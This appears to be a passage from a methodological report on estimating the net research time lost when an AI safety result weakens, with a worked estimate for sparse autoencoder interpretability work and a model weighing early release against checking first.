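Earlier plans are the other main evidence. A grant proposal, a fellowship's project list or a code repository may show that a team had chosen the topic before the result came out. The estimator can also ask lead authors about their plans, but dated documents are better because people may misremember what they had planned once a project has failed. A plan to study the same topic with a different method does not count as the same line of work unless that method would have had the same flaw.

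If few documents exist, growth in similar topics can stand in for them. Azoulay and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study what happens to a field after a retraction. They defined a field around each retracted paper using PubMed's similarity measure, which relies on keywords that professional indexers assign. They built comparison fields the same way around the papers printed next to the retracted one in the journal, then counted the new papers in each field every year.

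An estimator can do the same around the date of a result's release. Suppose a topic had 10 papers in the year before the release and 50 in the year after, while the number of papers on similar topics doubled. Without the result, the topic would have had about 20 papers, so a is 20/50, or 0.4. This comparison is reliable only if the topics grew at similar rates before the release.

In a small field, this method can underestimate a. If the result drew people away from the similar topics, those topics grew more slowly than they would have otherwise, and the 20 is too low. Topics that draw on different researchers make better comparisons.

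### What the same people would have done instead

To estimate v, the estimator can sample 20 lead authors from the dependent work, find the project each did immediately before it and the one immediately after, and rate both projects by how well the findings held up and whether anyone used them. If the earlier projects average 0.7 and the later ones 0.9, then 0.8 is a reasonable central value.

Both figures are biased. The earlier projects may be worse because the researchers had less experience, and the later ones may be better because of skills the researchers learned on the dependent work. People who left research after a failed project have no later project to rate. But researchers who move far from their previous topic tend to have less impact with their new work, so the first project after a change may understate what they can do.

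The comparison should be with projects that people could realistically have chosen at the time. Using the most successful project of the period would be unfair, since nobody knew then that it would succeed.

The value of v will usually be below 1, because the alternatives can have the same weaknesses as the result that failed. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Sungmin Lee, 2026) cites a review of 82 papers that applied machine learning to equations describing fluids. Of those papers, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. A researcher who had chosen another new method over SAEs in 2024 might also have found later that a simpler one worked better.

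### What the dependent work left behind

The cost of tools and datasets is already in G. To estimate how much value they kept, the estimator looks at projects that used them after the window closed and did not need the weakened claim. A library that 30 such projects use has kept most of its value, while one that nobody has opened since the claim was weakened has probably kept very little.

Skills belong on both sides of the subtraction, because a fellow who spent three months on a failed method learned to run experiments and write papers but would have learned much the same on another project. Counting the training in r but not in v would understate the loss. Training affects the estimate only if it differed between the two projects, for example because one had a much better mentor.

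Negative findings are the hardest to value. Lee proposes three kinds:

- A methodological failure has a flaw in the approach itself, such as too small a sample. It is informative only if the error is common enough for a warning to help others.
- A substantive null result comes from a sound experiment that found no effect, and is almost always informative.
- An ambiguous failure could be due to either cause.

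Lee describes the scheme as preliminary and untested, but it gives the estimator a reason to assign different values to different kinds of failed projects. Suppose 100 months of dependent work consisted of 30 on tools with a retained value of 0.8, 40 on sound null results at 0.5, and 30 on methodological failures at 0.1. Then r is (24 + 20 + 3) ÷ 100, or 0.47. The three values are invented, and a real estimate needs a range for each.

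A finding also has to reach the people who could use it. According to Lee, about two thirds of null results from experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation were never written up. The value of the sound null results in the example would fall from 0.5 to about 0.17, and r would fall to about 0.34, if only a third of them reached anyone else and the rest were worth nothing to other people. AI safety researchers may share null results more often, since a forum post takes less work than a paper, so the estimator should check how many were published before using the one-third figure.

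Citations are a poor measure of how much value a single project kept. Huang and colleagues followed papers that cited retracted work. In the fifth year, the middle half of these papers ranged from 72% fewer citations than their comparisons to 58% more, so at least a quarter did much better than their comparisons.

### Asking several people for ranges

*G* is mostly a count, but it includes judgements about how far each project relied on the claim. Documents and comparisons give some evidence about *a*. Evidence can narrow the range for *v* and *r*, but both remain judgements because nobody can observe the alternative projects, and people disagree about the value of a tool or a failed experiment.

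The estimator should therefore ask several people, including someone who worked on the original result, someone who built on it, a critic, and someone with no stake in it. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Give everyone the same evidence and the same definition of a normally productive month.
2. Ask each person separately for a low and a high value that they would be surprised to see exceeded, and only then for a central value. Starting with the central value tends to make ranges too narrow.
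3. Share the answers and reasons without names, and let people revise their own.
4. Calculate a net loss for each person, then report the median and the spread.

It helps to ask a concrete question instead of asking for r directly. The estimator might ask, "If these projects took ten months, how many months of successful work would be as valuable as what they left behind?" An answer of five gives an r of 0.5.

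Suppose five people give these central values for a gross exposure of 1,000 months:

| Person | a | v | r | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the original result | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Lead of a dependent project | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 80 |
| Funder | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 180 |
| Researcher with no stake | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Critic | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 400 |

The median is 180 and the range is 0 to 400. Combining the lowest a, the highest v and the lowest r from different people would give 480, which none of them believes. Someone who rates failed projects generously will probably do so for both v and r, so each person's two answers should stay together. The same steps give a range for each person. If the funder thinks r could be from 0.3 to 0.7, the funder's range is 60 to 300.

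A spread this wide should appear in the final estimate. If the group argued until everyone agreed on 180, readers would see a precise number and never learn that the critic's estimate had been more than twice as high.

### Waste or the ordinary cost of exploration

Much of the disagreement about r comes from a broader dispute over unproductive follow-up, which some people treat as avoidable waste. Azoulay and colleagues write that if researchers unwittingly build on false or shaky results, "their effort is wasted and scientific progress stifled". The estimate that 85% of health research is wasted comes from a similar concern. Taken literally, this view puts r at 0. If v is 1, the loss in the main example is then 600 months, which is everything except the work that would have happened anyway.

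*Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (Shiffrin, Börner and Stigler, 2017) makes the case for the other side. It argues that science proceeds by trial and error, and that nobody can tell at publication which promising results will hold up. Researchers therefore start with cheap studies and save the expensive ones for leads that survive. In exploratory research, the only loss from a mistake is sometimes the resources people spend on a false lead. On this view, r is close to v and the net loss is close to zero.

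Shiffrin and colleagues accept that poor research practices need to improve, but warn that some remedies could slow progress. Replicating more studies, for example, would take money and time away from new work. They also argue that scientists are sceptical readers who discard most invalid reports before investing much in them. This defence is weaker for the results that matter to an estimator, because a result with 1,000 months of work built on it is one those readers did not discard. They also cite evidence that science is progressing quickly, but they admit that nobody has a feasible way to measure the rate of progress, and science could progress quickly while still wasting a lot of effort.

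A third position is that failure is wasteful only when people don't report it and others repeat it. *The Last Human-Written Paper* takes this view of its AI agent runs. Runs that fell short of the reference score used 59.2% of all tokens. Of that share, 44.8 percentage points went to runs with no measurable improvement and 14.4 to runs that rediscovered what other agents had already found. By this count, about a quarter of the tokens in unsuccessful runs went to repetition. On the open-ended tasks most like research, 73.4% of runs fell short, compared with 0.7% on the most clearly defined tasks.

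Lee explains that researchers left so many failures unreported because finding a record of one used to take more effort than trying the idea again. Lee argues that language models have reversed this by making such records easy to search, but offers no test of the claim. The number of hidden failures may be large. Lee cites a comparison of psychology papers in which 96% of standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome.

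Unreported failures may matter more as AI systems do more research. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that agents built on similar models are likely to follow similar paths, so many could pursue the same dead end at once. Agents can write up a failure easily, but an institution that spent heavily on a negative finding gets nothing for sharing it. The paper suggests licensing fees when later research uses the finding.

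Sharing failures does not always help, but it can save time. *The Last Human-Written Paper* compared two AI agents on each of five research tasks. Both had the official solution, but only one had a structured record of earlier attempts, including dead ends. That agent made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. On one programming task, it chose a good approach after 9 minutes, while the other took 395 minutes to notice the same idea. On another task, the agent without the record tried a known dead end after 19 minutes, abandoned it, and tried it again almost six hours into the run.

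The agent with the record got the better final score on only three of the five tasks. On the other two, it kept to the ideas in the record while the other agent found something better. When the researchers repeated those two tasks with an older model, the agent with the record won both. Five tasks are too few for a general rule, but the results suggest that a record of failures helps less when its reader could have found better ideas without it.

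The third position is the most useful for estimating r because it depends on facts that an estimator can check. Suppose ten teams each spend three months discovering that a method fails. If the first team's finding is worth 0.5 per month, the second team's confirmation is worth 0.2, and the other eight findings are worth nothing, the average r is 0.07. If the ten teams had tested the method on ten different problems, each finding might be worth 0.5.

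How much of the repetition was avoidable depends on when each team started. The first team's report could have saved up to 27 months if it was published before the other nine began, but none if all ten started in the same week. AI safety researchers often start follow-up projects within weeks of a release, so the second case may be common. The repetition still lowers r in that case, but better reporting could not have prevented it.

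### Leaving a field too sharply

When a result fails, people can also overreact and abandon sound work. Azoulay and colleagues looked for this after 1,104 retractions of biomedical papers. They graded each retraction by how much it left for other researchers to build on, then examined citations to earlier papers by other people on the same topic.

| Grade | Meaning | Retractions | Fall in citations to related papers |
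|---|---|---|---|
| Absent shoulders | Fraud or a serious mistake makes the results invalid | 589 | 6.2% |
| Shaky shoulders | The results are uncertain or partly invalid | 289 | 8.7% |
| Strong shoulders | The findings are unaffected, as when a publisher prints a paper twice | 202 | No clear change |

The team could not find a notice for the other 24. Across all the retractions, citations fell by about 6%. The difference between the absent and shaky grades could be due to chance. The fall in citations grew over the following years with no sign of recovery, and the average field lost about 75 citations.

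New work fell by more. In the fields around the 589 invalid papers, the study's coefficients imply 27% fewer new papers than in comparison fields, 68% fewer grants from the National Institutes of Health, and 74% less grant money. The funding figures probably overstate the drop in the agency's willingness to fund these fields. Azoulay and colleagues counted a grant only if it led to a paper in the field within three years, so measured funding would have fallen even if researchers received the same grants but used them to publish on something else.

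Leaving a field is sensible if the retraction shows that it has less to offer than people thought. But researchers might also leave to protect their reputations, and two findings suggest that some did. When papers were retracted as invalid, related work lost 7.8% of its citations if the cause was deliberate deception and none, on average, if it was an honest mistake. Authors at companies, who presumably worry less about academic status, hardly reduced their citations to related papers, although they cut citations to the retracted papers as much as academics did. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other explanations. For example, fraud in one paper might reasonably make people suspect undiscovered fraud in others.

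Overreaction to a discredited result can do harm, as in the case of Woo-Suk Hwang. In 2005, Hwang's team claimed in the journal Science to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The journal retracted the paper within a year, South Korea cut back its investment in stem cell research for five years, and some scientists left the field. In late 2007, researchers at Harvard showed that some of the team's lesser claims contained useful insights into other ways of producing such cells.

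Most weakened AI safety results involve no deception, so honest mistakes are the closer comparison. In those cases, related papers lost no citations on average, but the study did not separately report how much new papers and funding fell. An estimator should therefore not assume that a weakened safety result will reduce the work around it by 27%. Overreaction is still possible, and at least one defender of SAEs thinks it has happened with SAEs.

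The cost of overreaction can be estimated with a similar subtraction:

extra cost = months moved out of sound work × (value of a month there − value of a month in the new topic)

Suppose that in the year after a critique, people move 400 researcher-months out of a topic. 250 of those months would have relied on the failed claim, so moving them was right. The other 150 would have relied on claims that still stand. If a month of that work would have been worth 0.9, and a month in the new topic is worth 0.7 while people learn it, the additional loss is 150 × 0.2, or 30 researcher-months. If a month in the new topic is worth more than a month in the old one, the loss is negative and there was no overreaction.

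This loss belongs on a separate line from the 180 months in the main example, because it arises after the window closes and has a different remedy. Many retraction notices leave the reason unclear, so Azoulay and colleagues recommend that journals use standard codes for it. Anyone writing a critique of an AI safety result can help in a similar way by listing the claims that still stand.

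## A worked estimate for sparse autoencoders

Between October 2023 and March 2025, researchers probably spent between 120 and 900 researcher-months on work that relied on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) beating simpler methods at practical tasks. The net loss is much smaller, with a central value of 77 researcher-months, or about $1.4 million. Most of the inputs behind these figures are judgements, so each input is labelled as sourced (taken from a published page), calculated (from other inputs), or assumed (a judgement that a reader may want to replace).

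The period starts with the release of *Towards Monosemanticity* because some people probably had practical uses in mind from the beginning, even though the practical claim is assumed to date from May 2024. The start date affects the estimate less than several other inputs do.

### Starting from staff

The 2025 count of AI safety staff lists ten interpretability organisations with 122 full-time equivalents between them (sourced). That count dates from September 2025, and the middle of the 18-month period is the start of July 2024, about 1.2 years earlier. At the count's fitted growth rate of 21% a year (sourced), the number of staff in mid-2024 was

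122 ÷ 1.21^1.2 ≈ 97

Over 18 months, 97 people supply about 1,750 researcher-months (calculated).

Nobody has published what share of this time went to SAEs. The abstract of Nanda's talk *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes them as "a big focus" of recent work in the area, so a very small share is unlikely. An assumed share of 20% to 60% gives 350 to 1,050 researcher-months, and an assumed central share of 40% gives about 700.

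The 97 could be wrong in several ways. Six of the ten organisations, with 57 of the 122 staff, were founded in 2024, so they can't have worked on anything for the full 18 months. If they had half their 2025 staff for half the period, the 1,750 months would fall to about 1,190. The 122 also includes all 40 Anthropic staff in the count, whatever they worked on.

Other errors make the figure too low. It leaves out Google DeepMind's team, one of the teams that worked most on SAEs. Eight people signed that team's March 2025 post, and if all eight had worked on SAEs for 18 months, they would add 144 researcher-months to the 122. The figure also leaves out most university researchers and fellows.

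### Starting from papers and posts

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), the most recent survey of the field, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues collected 199 records, merged duplicates, and kept 138 studies. One is dated 2023, 18 are dated 2024, 53 2025, and 66 2026.

These years are a poor guide to when the work happened, because Lamsiyah and colleagues date each study by the version they cite, which is often the conference version. For example, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* was on LessWrong in June 2024 but counts towards 2025, and Heap and colleagues' test of random models came out in 2025 but counts towards 2026. At least about 18 of the studies therefore belong to the period, and the true number could be above 70. The survey is also selective and mostly covers language models, so its count is a minimum.

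The dataset of papers from three large machine learning conferences gives a higher figure. It contains 370 AI safety papers from 2024 and 744 from 2025 (sourced). If two thirds of each year's papers report work from the 18 months (assumed, to allow for publication delay), that makes 743 papers. Across all years, 28% of the safety papers are about interpretability, which gives 208 papers (calculated). If 40% of those were about SAEs, there were 83. Shares of 20% and 60% would give 42 and 125. At 10 researcher-months each, the 83 papers took 830 researcher-months.

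Some work appeared only on forums. LessWrong's tag page *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* lists 177 posts, of which 132 date from October 2023 to March 2025 (counted from the listed dates). The busiest month was July 2024, with 17 posts. The average fell from about seven posts a month in that period to fewer than three a month over the next 13 months. This fits a window ending in spring 2025, although people may also have become less careful about tagging.

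The 132 posts represent fewer than 132 separate pieces of research. They include the announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity*, a set of coding exercises, DeepMind's negative results, one post that appears twice, and one arguing that language models are probably not conscious. Many others announce papers. If half of the 132 posts describe work that never became a conference paper, and each took one researcher-month, they add 66 months (assumed). Software and trained collections of SAEs add perhaps another 50 (assumed).

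The total is 830 + 66 + 50, or 946 researcher-months spent on SAEs, whether or not the work relied on the weakened claim.

### Comparing the two totals

The total from papers and posts is about a third higher than the 700 from the staff count, as it should be, because it includes universities and fellows. But both calculations assume the same 40% share, so their rough agreement is not evidence that the share is correct.

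The gap is larger when both estimates cover the same people. About 26% of the conference dataset's safety papers have a verified link to a safety organisation or funder. If that holds for SAE papers, people with such links spent about 216 months on the 83 papers. Adding all the tool-building and half the posts brings the total to about 300 months, but the staff count gives 700. The missing 400 months could be abandoned projects, unpublished company research or management. They could also be an error, because the gap would disappear if the staff count used a share of 17% instead of 40%. The 400 months are therefore included only in the high estimate.

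As a partial check, Shallow Review gives a headcount of 50 to 100 full-time equivalents for a slightly wider family of methods. That headcount would supply 900 to 1,800 person-months over the same length of time.

### How much of the work relied on the claim

Until someone reads the papers to find the dependent share, it can be estimated from the topics in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey. The table covers the 72 studies dated 2023 to 2025 and gives a dependent share for each topic, chosen by judgement.

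| Main topic | Studies | Counted, low | Counted, central | Counted, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text analysis | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Safety and alignment | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Design of the SAE itself | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Methods for describing and testing features | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linguistic structure | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
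| Speech and images | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 12 (17%) | 34 (47%) | 55 (76%) |

Rounded to the nearest 5%, the shares are 15%, 45% and 75% (assumed).

Safety studies are hard to assign because many of them steer models, and the steering claim is still in doubt. *Methodological disaster zone* describes the paper reporting that SAEs can beat simple baselines as a response to AxBench, a benchmark on which simple baselines won. A newer comparison in the survey also found an SAE worse at controlling which language a model answered in, with the SAE scoring 42.3 and a simple direction in the activations scoring 84.5. The two methods were applied at different layers, so the layer may explain part of the difference.

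The 18 design studies matter most to the central estimate. They tried to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately or with fewer active features, often without testing them on a practical task. In *Update on how we train SAEs*, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic write that their work aimed at a lower training loss and "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective". Whether such work relied on the practical claim depends on why people wanted better SAEs. A team that wanted more readable features didn't need SAEs to outperform other methods. But Smith and colleagues write that the field's large investment was most justified by the hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. On that view, most design work relied on practical success.

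The table has other weaknesses. It weights a small study as heavily as a large one, and it includes some text-analysis studies that used SAEs for discovery, which relied on a different claim. It also doesn't separate out critiques such as the one by Kantamneni and colleagues.

With the central share, gross exposure is 946 × 0.45, or about 426 researcher-months.

### From gross exposure to net loss

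The net-loss formula needs three more inputs, all of them assumed. We can choose them by imagining that someone had published a careful comparison of SAEs with linear probes in October 2023, alongside the first large SAE results.

Some of the 426 months, especially those spent on design, would have gone to SAEs anyway, because better SAEs would still have been useful for studying features. The central value for this share, *a*, is 0.4, with a range of 0.2 to 0.6.

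The central value of the best alternative, *v*, is 0.8, because other interpretability methods had their own problems.

The retained value, *r*, is 0.5. Much of the software is still in use, and DeepMind's team used SAEs to find a flaw in its data. agarriga gives another example from research on circuits, the chains of features through which a model reaches an answer. Researchers add an "error" node to the circuit, containing whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If this node matters a lot, they know the SAE has missed something important. SAEs can therefore be useful even though, by agarriga's account, current ones explain only about 80% of the variance in a model's activations.

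The central net loss is

426 × (1 − 0.4) × (0.8 − 0.5) ≈ 77 researcher-months

That is 18% of gross exposure and 8% of all the time spent on SAEs.

The assumed cost of a researcher-month is $18,000, with $15,000 for pay and overheads and $3,000 for computing. The assumed range is from $9,000, close to what funders paid independent researchers, to $40,000, which allows for a large share of company staff. At $18,000, gross exposure is about $7.7 million and the net loss is about $1.4 million. The total cost of SAE research over the 18 months, including work that did not rely on the claim, would be about $17 million.

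### How the errors combine

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Low, central, high | Label | Net loss in researcher-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interpretability papers on SAEs | 20%, 40%, 60% | Assumed | 43 to 111 |
| Researcher-months per paper | 8, 10, 12 | Calculated from fellowship data | 63 to 90 |
| Months on posts and tools | 53, 116, 232 | Assumed | 72 to 86 |
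| Unexplained staff time | 0, 0, 400 months | Calculated from assumed inputs | 77 to 109 |
| Share of SAE work that relied on the claim | 15%, 45%, 75% | Assumed | 26 to 128 |
| Share that would have happened anyway, *a* | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | Assumed | 51 to 102 |
| Value lost per month, *v* − *r* | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | Assumed | 26 to 128 |

Setting every input to its low value gives a net loss of 2 researcher-months, and setting every input to its high value gives 640. That range is too wide to be useful, and its endpoints are unlikely because each requires every judgement to be wrong in the same direction.

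If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel. When factors are multiplied, the usual way to allow for this is to work with ratios and logarithms:

1. Divide the highest net loss for each input by the central 77. For the share that relied on the claim, this is 128 ÷ 77, or 1.67.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each ratio, square it, and add up the squares. The total here is 0.90.
3. Take the square root, 0.95, and turn it back into a ratio. This gives e^0.95, or about 2.6.
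4. Multiply the central value by this ratio. The upper end of the range is about 200 researcher-months.

For the lower end, the estimator divides 77 by the lowest net loss for each input and follows the same steps. The combined ratio is about 5.6, which gives a lower end of 14. The lower end is proportionally further from the centre because two of the inputs can fall to a third of their central value but cannot double.

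The same method gives the other ranges:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross exposure, researcher-months | 120 | 430 | 900 |
| Net loss, researcher-months | 14 | 77 | 200 |
| Gross exposure, dollars | $1.8 million | $7.7 million | $23 million |
| Net loss, dollars | $0.2 million | $1.4 million | $4.8 million |

These are not 95% intervals, because nobody measured how often such judgements turn out to be wrong.

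The errors are probably not fully independent either, because someone who thinks most SAE research relied on the practical claim is also likely to think that little of it kept its value. If those two judgements were perfectly correlated, the net loss would range from 8 to 250 researcher-months instead of 14 to 200.

These two inputs also affect the estimate most, and by the same amount. Together they account for 58% of the squared error above the central value and 82% of the squared error below it. The number of months per paper takes some effort to establish but affects the estimate far less.

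The share that relied on the claim is much the easier of the two to improve. If someone read a random 100 of the papers and posts and found that 45% of the work relied on the claim, sampling error would leave a range of roughly 35% to 55%. The net loss would then run from 20 to 175 researcher-months. That range is still wide, mainly because reading can't show what the same people would have achieved on other projects.

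The start date has a smaller effect. Of the 132 LessWrong posts, 94 date from May 2024 or later. If research effort followed the same pattern, starting the count in May 2024 would exclude 29% of the effort and reduce the central net loss from 77 to about 55 researcher-months.

### If SAEs remain useful for discovery

Like Nanda and Peng et al., Lamsiyah et al. recommend probes for known concepts and see a stronger case for SAEs in discovering new ones. They also consider an SAE more attractive when researchers can reuse its list of features across many questions.

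This view changes two of the inputs. The 18 design studies no longer count as dependent, because a better SAE is also a better tool for discovery. Only 16 of the 72 studies remain, or 22%, which rounds to 20%. The net loss falls from 77 to 34 researcher-months. Retained value should also rise, since people can use the same software and trained SAEs for discovery. If *r* goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the net loss falls further, to 23 months:

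946 × 0.20 × 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.6) ≈ 23

At $18,000 a month, this comes to about $0.4 million, 70% below the main estimate. Gross exposure falls from 426 to 189 months. If *r* reached 0.8, there would be no net loss.

A value that high would need evidence that SAEs are better at discovery than the alternatives, not just capable of it. One participant in the discussion below the DeepMind post, who liked SAEs for generating hypotheses, thought this was still unclear. Some rival techniques need only a model's inputs and outputs, and others avoid the large initial cost of training an SAE.

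A reader who rejects the discovery view can use the same formula with a dependent share of 75% and an *r* of 0.3, which gives a net loss of 946 × 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 213 researcher-months. The dispute over what SAEs are good for therefore changes the estimate about ninefold, from 23 to 213, even if both sides agree on how many people worked on them.

### Opinions on over-investment

Smith and colleagues' remark that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs was speculation, so it can't confirm the estimated net loss of 8% of the time spent on them. The estimate can't confirm the remark either, because it depends on values of *v* and *r* chosen by people who already knew the team's opinion.

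The DeepMind remark is about where researchers should put their effort from March 2025 onwards, while the estimate is about what they lost before then. A field can be over-invested in a method even if its earlier work on it was a reasonable bet. Smith and colleagues also thought future SAE research would be valuable if it concentrated on the method's limitations instead of small improvements in reconstruction.

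The replies were mixed. One participant agreed that SAEs were underperforming relative to the field's investment in them, and had already moved away from this kind of work. Marks thought some of the failures reflected on interpretability as a whole. He reasoned that if a simple method that doesn't look inside the model can do a job as well as an SAE, the job needed less interpretability than people had supposed. He counts most uses of linear probes as such methods, since people use them only as classifiers.

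His argument matters for *v* because researchers gave up less by working on SAEs if other interpretability projects would also have lost to simple baselines. Lowering *v* from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the central net loss from 77 to 51 researcher-months. The effect is smaller if those researchers could easily have moved to a different area of safety research.

Marks also thinks discovery accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. He sees more value in overseeing a model's reasoning when no labelled data can isolate the part that matters. In one of his experiments, SAE features helped remove the influence of gender, without gender labels, from a classifier that guessed people's jobs from short biographies. It later turned out that simply deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that this makes the result less convincing, but he doesn't think it defeats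 the general argument. Another participant doubted that suitable labelled data would often be unavailable in practice, because people could put the same effort into creating it.

Elsewhere, agarriga calls SAEs the best attempt so far at separating out the concepts a model uses and wants more engineering work on them, but says they did not help at all in agarriga's own research. agarriga attributes much of the method's popularity to Neel Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers he mentored. If that is right, a single mentor can have a large effect on gross exposure, and fellowship project lists would be a good place to look for dependent work.

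Dan Hendrycks of xAI has criticised Anthropic's focus on SAEs in a post quoted in *SAE vs. RepE*. His criticism relies partly on DeepMind's result on harmful requests and its decision to give SAEs lower priority, so an estimator who treated his opinion and DeepMind's as independent would give that experiment too much weight.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives a reason to be careful about low values of *r*. He notes that researchers once dismissed neural networks as a dead end, and he recommends judging claims one at a time instead of rejecting whole areas. He is defending interpretability in general, not SAEs, and he writes that he still has no success story to point to in AI safety. This example suggests that some of the value of the 2024 work may not be visible yet, in which case an *r* estimated in 2026 would be too low. But such examples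 leave out the dismissed areas that never recovered, so they cannot show how much higher *r* should be.

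## Comparing the loss with the time gained by early release

Early release can also save researchers time. In 2022 Lee Sharkey and colleagues at the AI company Conjecture released an interim report that proposed using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models. Sharkey later guessed that the report had gained this line of research "0.1 to 4 counterfactual months of progress", meaning that without it the same progress would have come between three days and four months later.

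Two teams built on the idea in 2023: Cunningham and colleagues, whom Sharkey supervised, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. Sharkey thinks this partly vindicates Conjecture's policy at the time, which was to publish quick, rough results, and he adds that some benefits of such a policy take a long time to appear. But he is judging his own work, and he probably wrote before the negative results of 2025, because he still expected SAEs to remain a central method.

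Sharkey regrets that the report divided the penalty on active features by the total number of features, which made the penalty too weak in large SAEs and the right settings harder to find. Logan Smith noticed the mistake while working on the follow-up by Cunningham and colleagues, so early release exposed the error but also passed it on to people who used the method.

Sharkey and his colleagues also estimated that a small model, whose activations were lists of 256 numbers, might contain more than 100,000 features. If that was right, applying the method to the largest models could cost more than training them. They called the evidence "very weak" and "tentative", but Sharkey had the impression that many people read too much into the number. He now thinks leaving the estimate out of the report could have prevented the misunderstanding.

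### Converting calendar months

Sharkey's guess is in calendar months for a whole line of research, but the losses in earlier sections are in researcher-months. If 30 people work on the line, 0.1 to 4 calendar months equals at most 3 to 120 researcher-months.

The true gain is smaller because those people would have done other useful work in the meantime. If a month on the new line is worth 1.3 normally productive months and a month of their other work is worth 1, each person gains 0.3 of a normally productive month for every month saved. The total gain is then about 1 to 36 researcher-months.

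The number of people to count depends on how long the head start lasts. Suppose only 5 people would have switched to SAEs straight away, and another team would have released the same idea four months later. If the head start ends when the second team publishes, the gain is at most 5 × 4 × 0.3, or 6 researcher-months. If everything that followed also happened four months sooner, the people who joined later benefited too, and 30 people is closer to the right number.

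Subtracting any of these gains from the worked estimate's central net loss of 77 researcher-months would be a mistake. That loss comes from the later claim that SAEs beat simpler methods at practical tasks, while Sharkey's gain comes from the proposal to use SAEs at all.

### Release now or check first

Suppose a team has a new method for monitoring language models. It can release the method today, or first spend three months comparing it with simpler ones. The choice depends on seven inputs, all invented for this example.

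| Input | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the result holds | p | 0.7 |
| People who will follow it up | N | 30 |
| Delay if the team checks first | d | 3 months |
| Advantage of the new line over other work, per month | s | 0.3 |
| Share of faults that the check would catch | c | 0.5 |
| Exposure window if the result is faulty | w | 12 months |
| Net loss as a share of the time spent | k | 0.4 |

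The number of followers can come from a staff count. The value k is the net loss divided by gross exposure, from the formula in the earlier section on subtraction.

If the result holds, releasing it now lets people start three months sooner:

gain = p × N × d × s = 0.7 × 30 × 3 × 0.3 ≈ 19 researcher-months

If the result is faulty, releasing it now causes a loss that the check might have prevented:

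loss = (1 − p) × c × N × w × k = 0.3 × 0.5 × 30 × 12 × 0.4 ≈ 22 researcher-months

Before rounding, the figures are 18.9 and 21.6, so checking first is better by 2.7 researcher-months. But the check takes three months, and if one person works on it full-time, those 3 researcher-months make releasing now slightly better.

For simplicity, the model assumes that everyone starts as soon as the result is out, that faults the check misses cause the same loss whenever the team releases, and that the check never rejects a sound result. If it rejected sound results 5% of the time, and each rejected result took another team a year to rediscover, the expected loss would be 0.7 × 0.05 × 30 × 12 × 0.3, or 3.8 researcher-months. That alone would make releasing now the better choice.

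The gain and the loss are both proportional to the number of followers, so a result's popularity increases both without changing which is larger. Popularity matters only in deciding whether a check is worth the time it takes. In the example, checking saves 0.09 researcher-months per follower, so a check that takes 3 researcher-months is worthwhile only if at least 34 people will follow up the result.

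The next table changes one input at a time and ignores the cost of the check.

| Input | Value in the example | Releasing now is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the result holds | 70% | above 73% |
| Delay | 3 months | above 3.4 months |
| Advantage per month | 0.3 | above 0.34 |
| Faults caught | 50% | below 44% |
| Exposure window | 12 months | below 10.5 months |
| Net-loss share | 0.4 | below 0.35 |

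Nobody can tell a 70% chance from a 73% chance in advance, so this example is effectively a tie. Larger changes give clearer answers. In the central estimate for SAEs, the net loss was 18% of gross exposure. Using that 0.18 here instead of 0.4 cuts the loss to about 10 researcher-months and makes releasing now better by 9 researcher-months.

A short check is much easier to justify. A one-week delay, about a quarter of a month, loses 1.6 researcher-months. Catching every fault would save 43 researcher-months, so the check would save more time than the delay loses if it caught 4% of faults. The 10 to 25 hours suggested in zroe1's thread for checking a safety paper would fit into a week.

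The same reasoning helps a team decide when to stop checking. Each extra month of delay loses 0.7 × 30 × 0.3, or 6.3 researcher-months, so another month of checking is worthwhile only if it finds at least another 15% of all faults. The team should begin with quick tests that find many faults, such as a comparison with a linear probe, and stop when another month would find less than 15%.

A short check can also give the wrong answer, as the two-week sprint by Kantamneni and Engels did when it favoured SAE probes. A team that relied on the sprint would have released the claim with more confidence.

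### Releasing early with a warning

A team can also release the result before finishing the check. The gain is still 18.9 researcher-months if everyone starts immediately. If the check finds a fault after three months and everyone hears immediately, the exposure window is 3 months instead of 12, and the loss falls from 21.6 to 5.4 researcher-months. Releasing first is then better than checking first by 13.5 researcher-months.

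News of a fault takes time to spread, as Potts says it did with SAEs. One cause of such delays, according to IFP, is that early-career researchers who can't reproduce a famous result often assume the mistake is their own and move on without telling anyone.

Warnings can help, depending on what they say. The table shows how many researcher-months each kind of early release gains or loses compared with checking first. The figures are based on two assumptions. A general warning makes half of the 30 people wait for the check. A specific warning lets everyone start but steers them towards safer uses, which halves the net-loss share to 0.2.

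| Time for news of a fault to spread | None | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | +13.5 | +2.7 | −2.7 |
| General warning | +6.8 | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| Specific warning | +16.2 | +10.8 | +8.1 |

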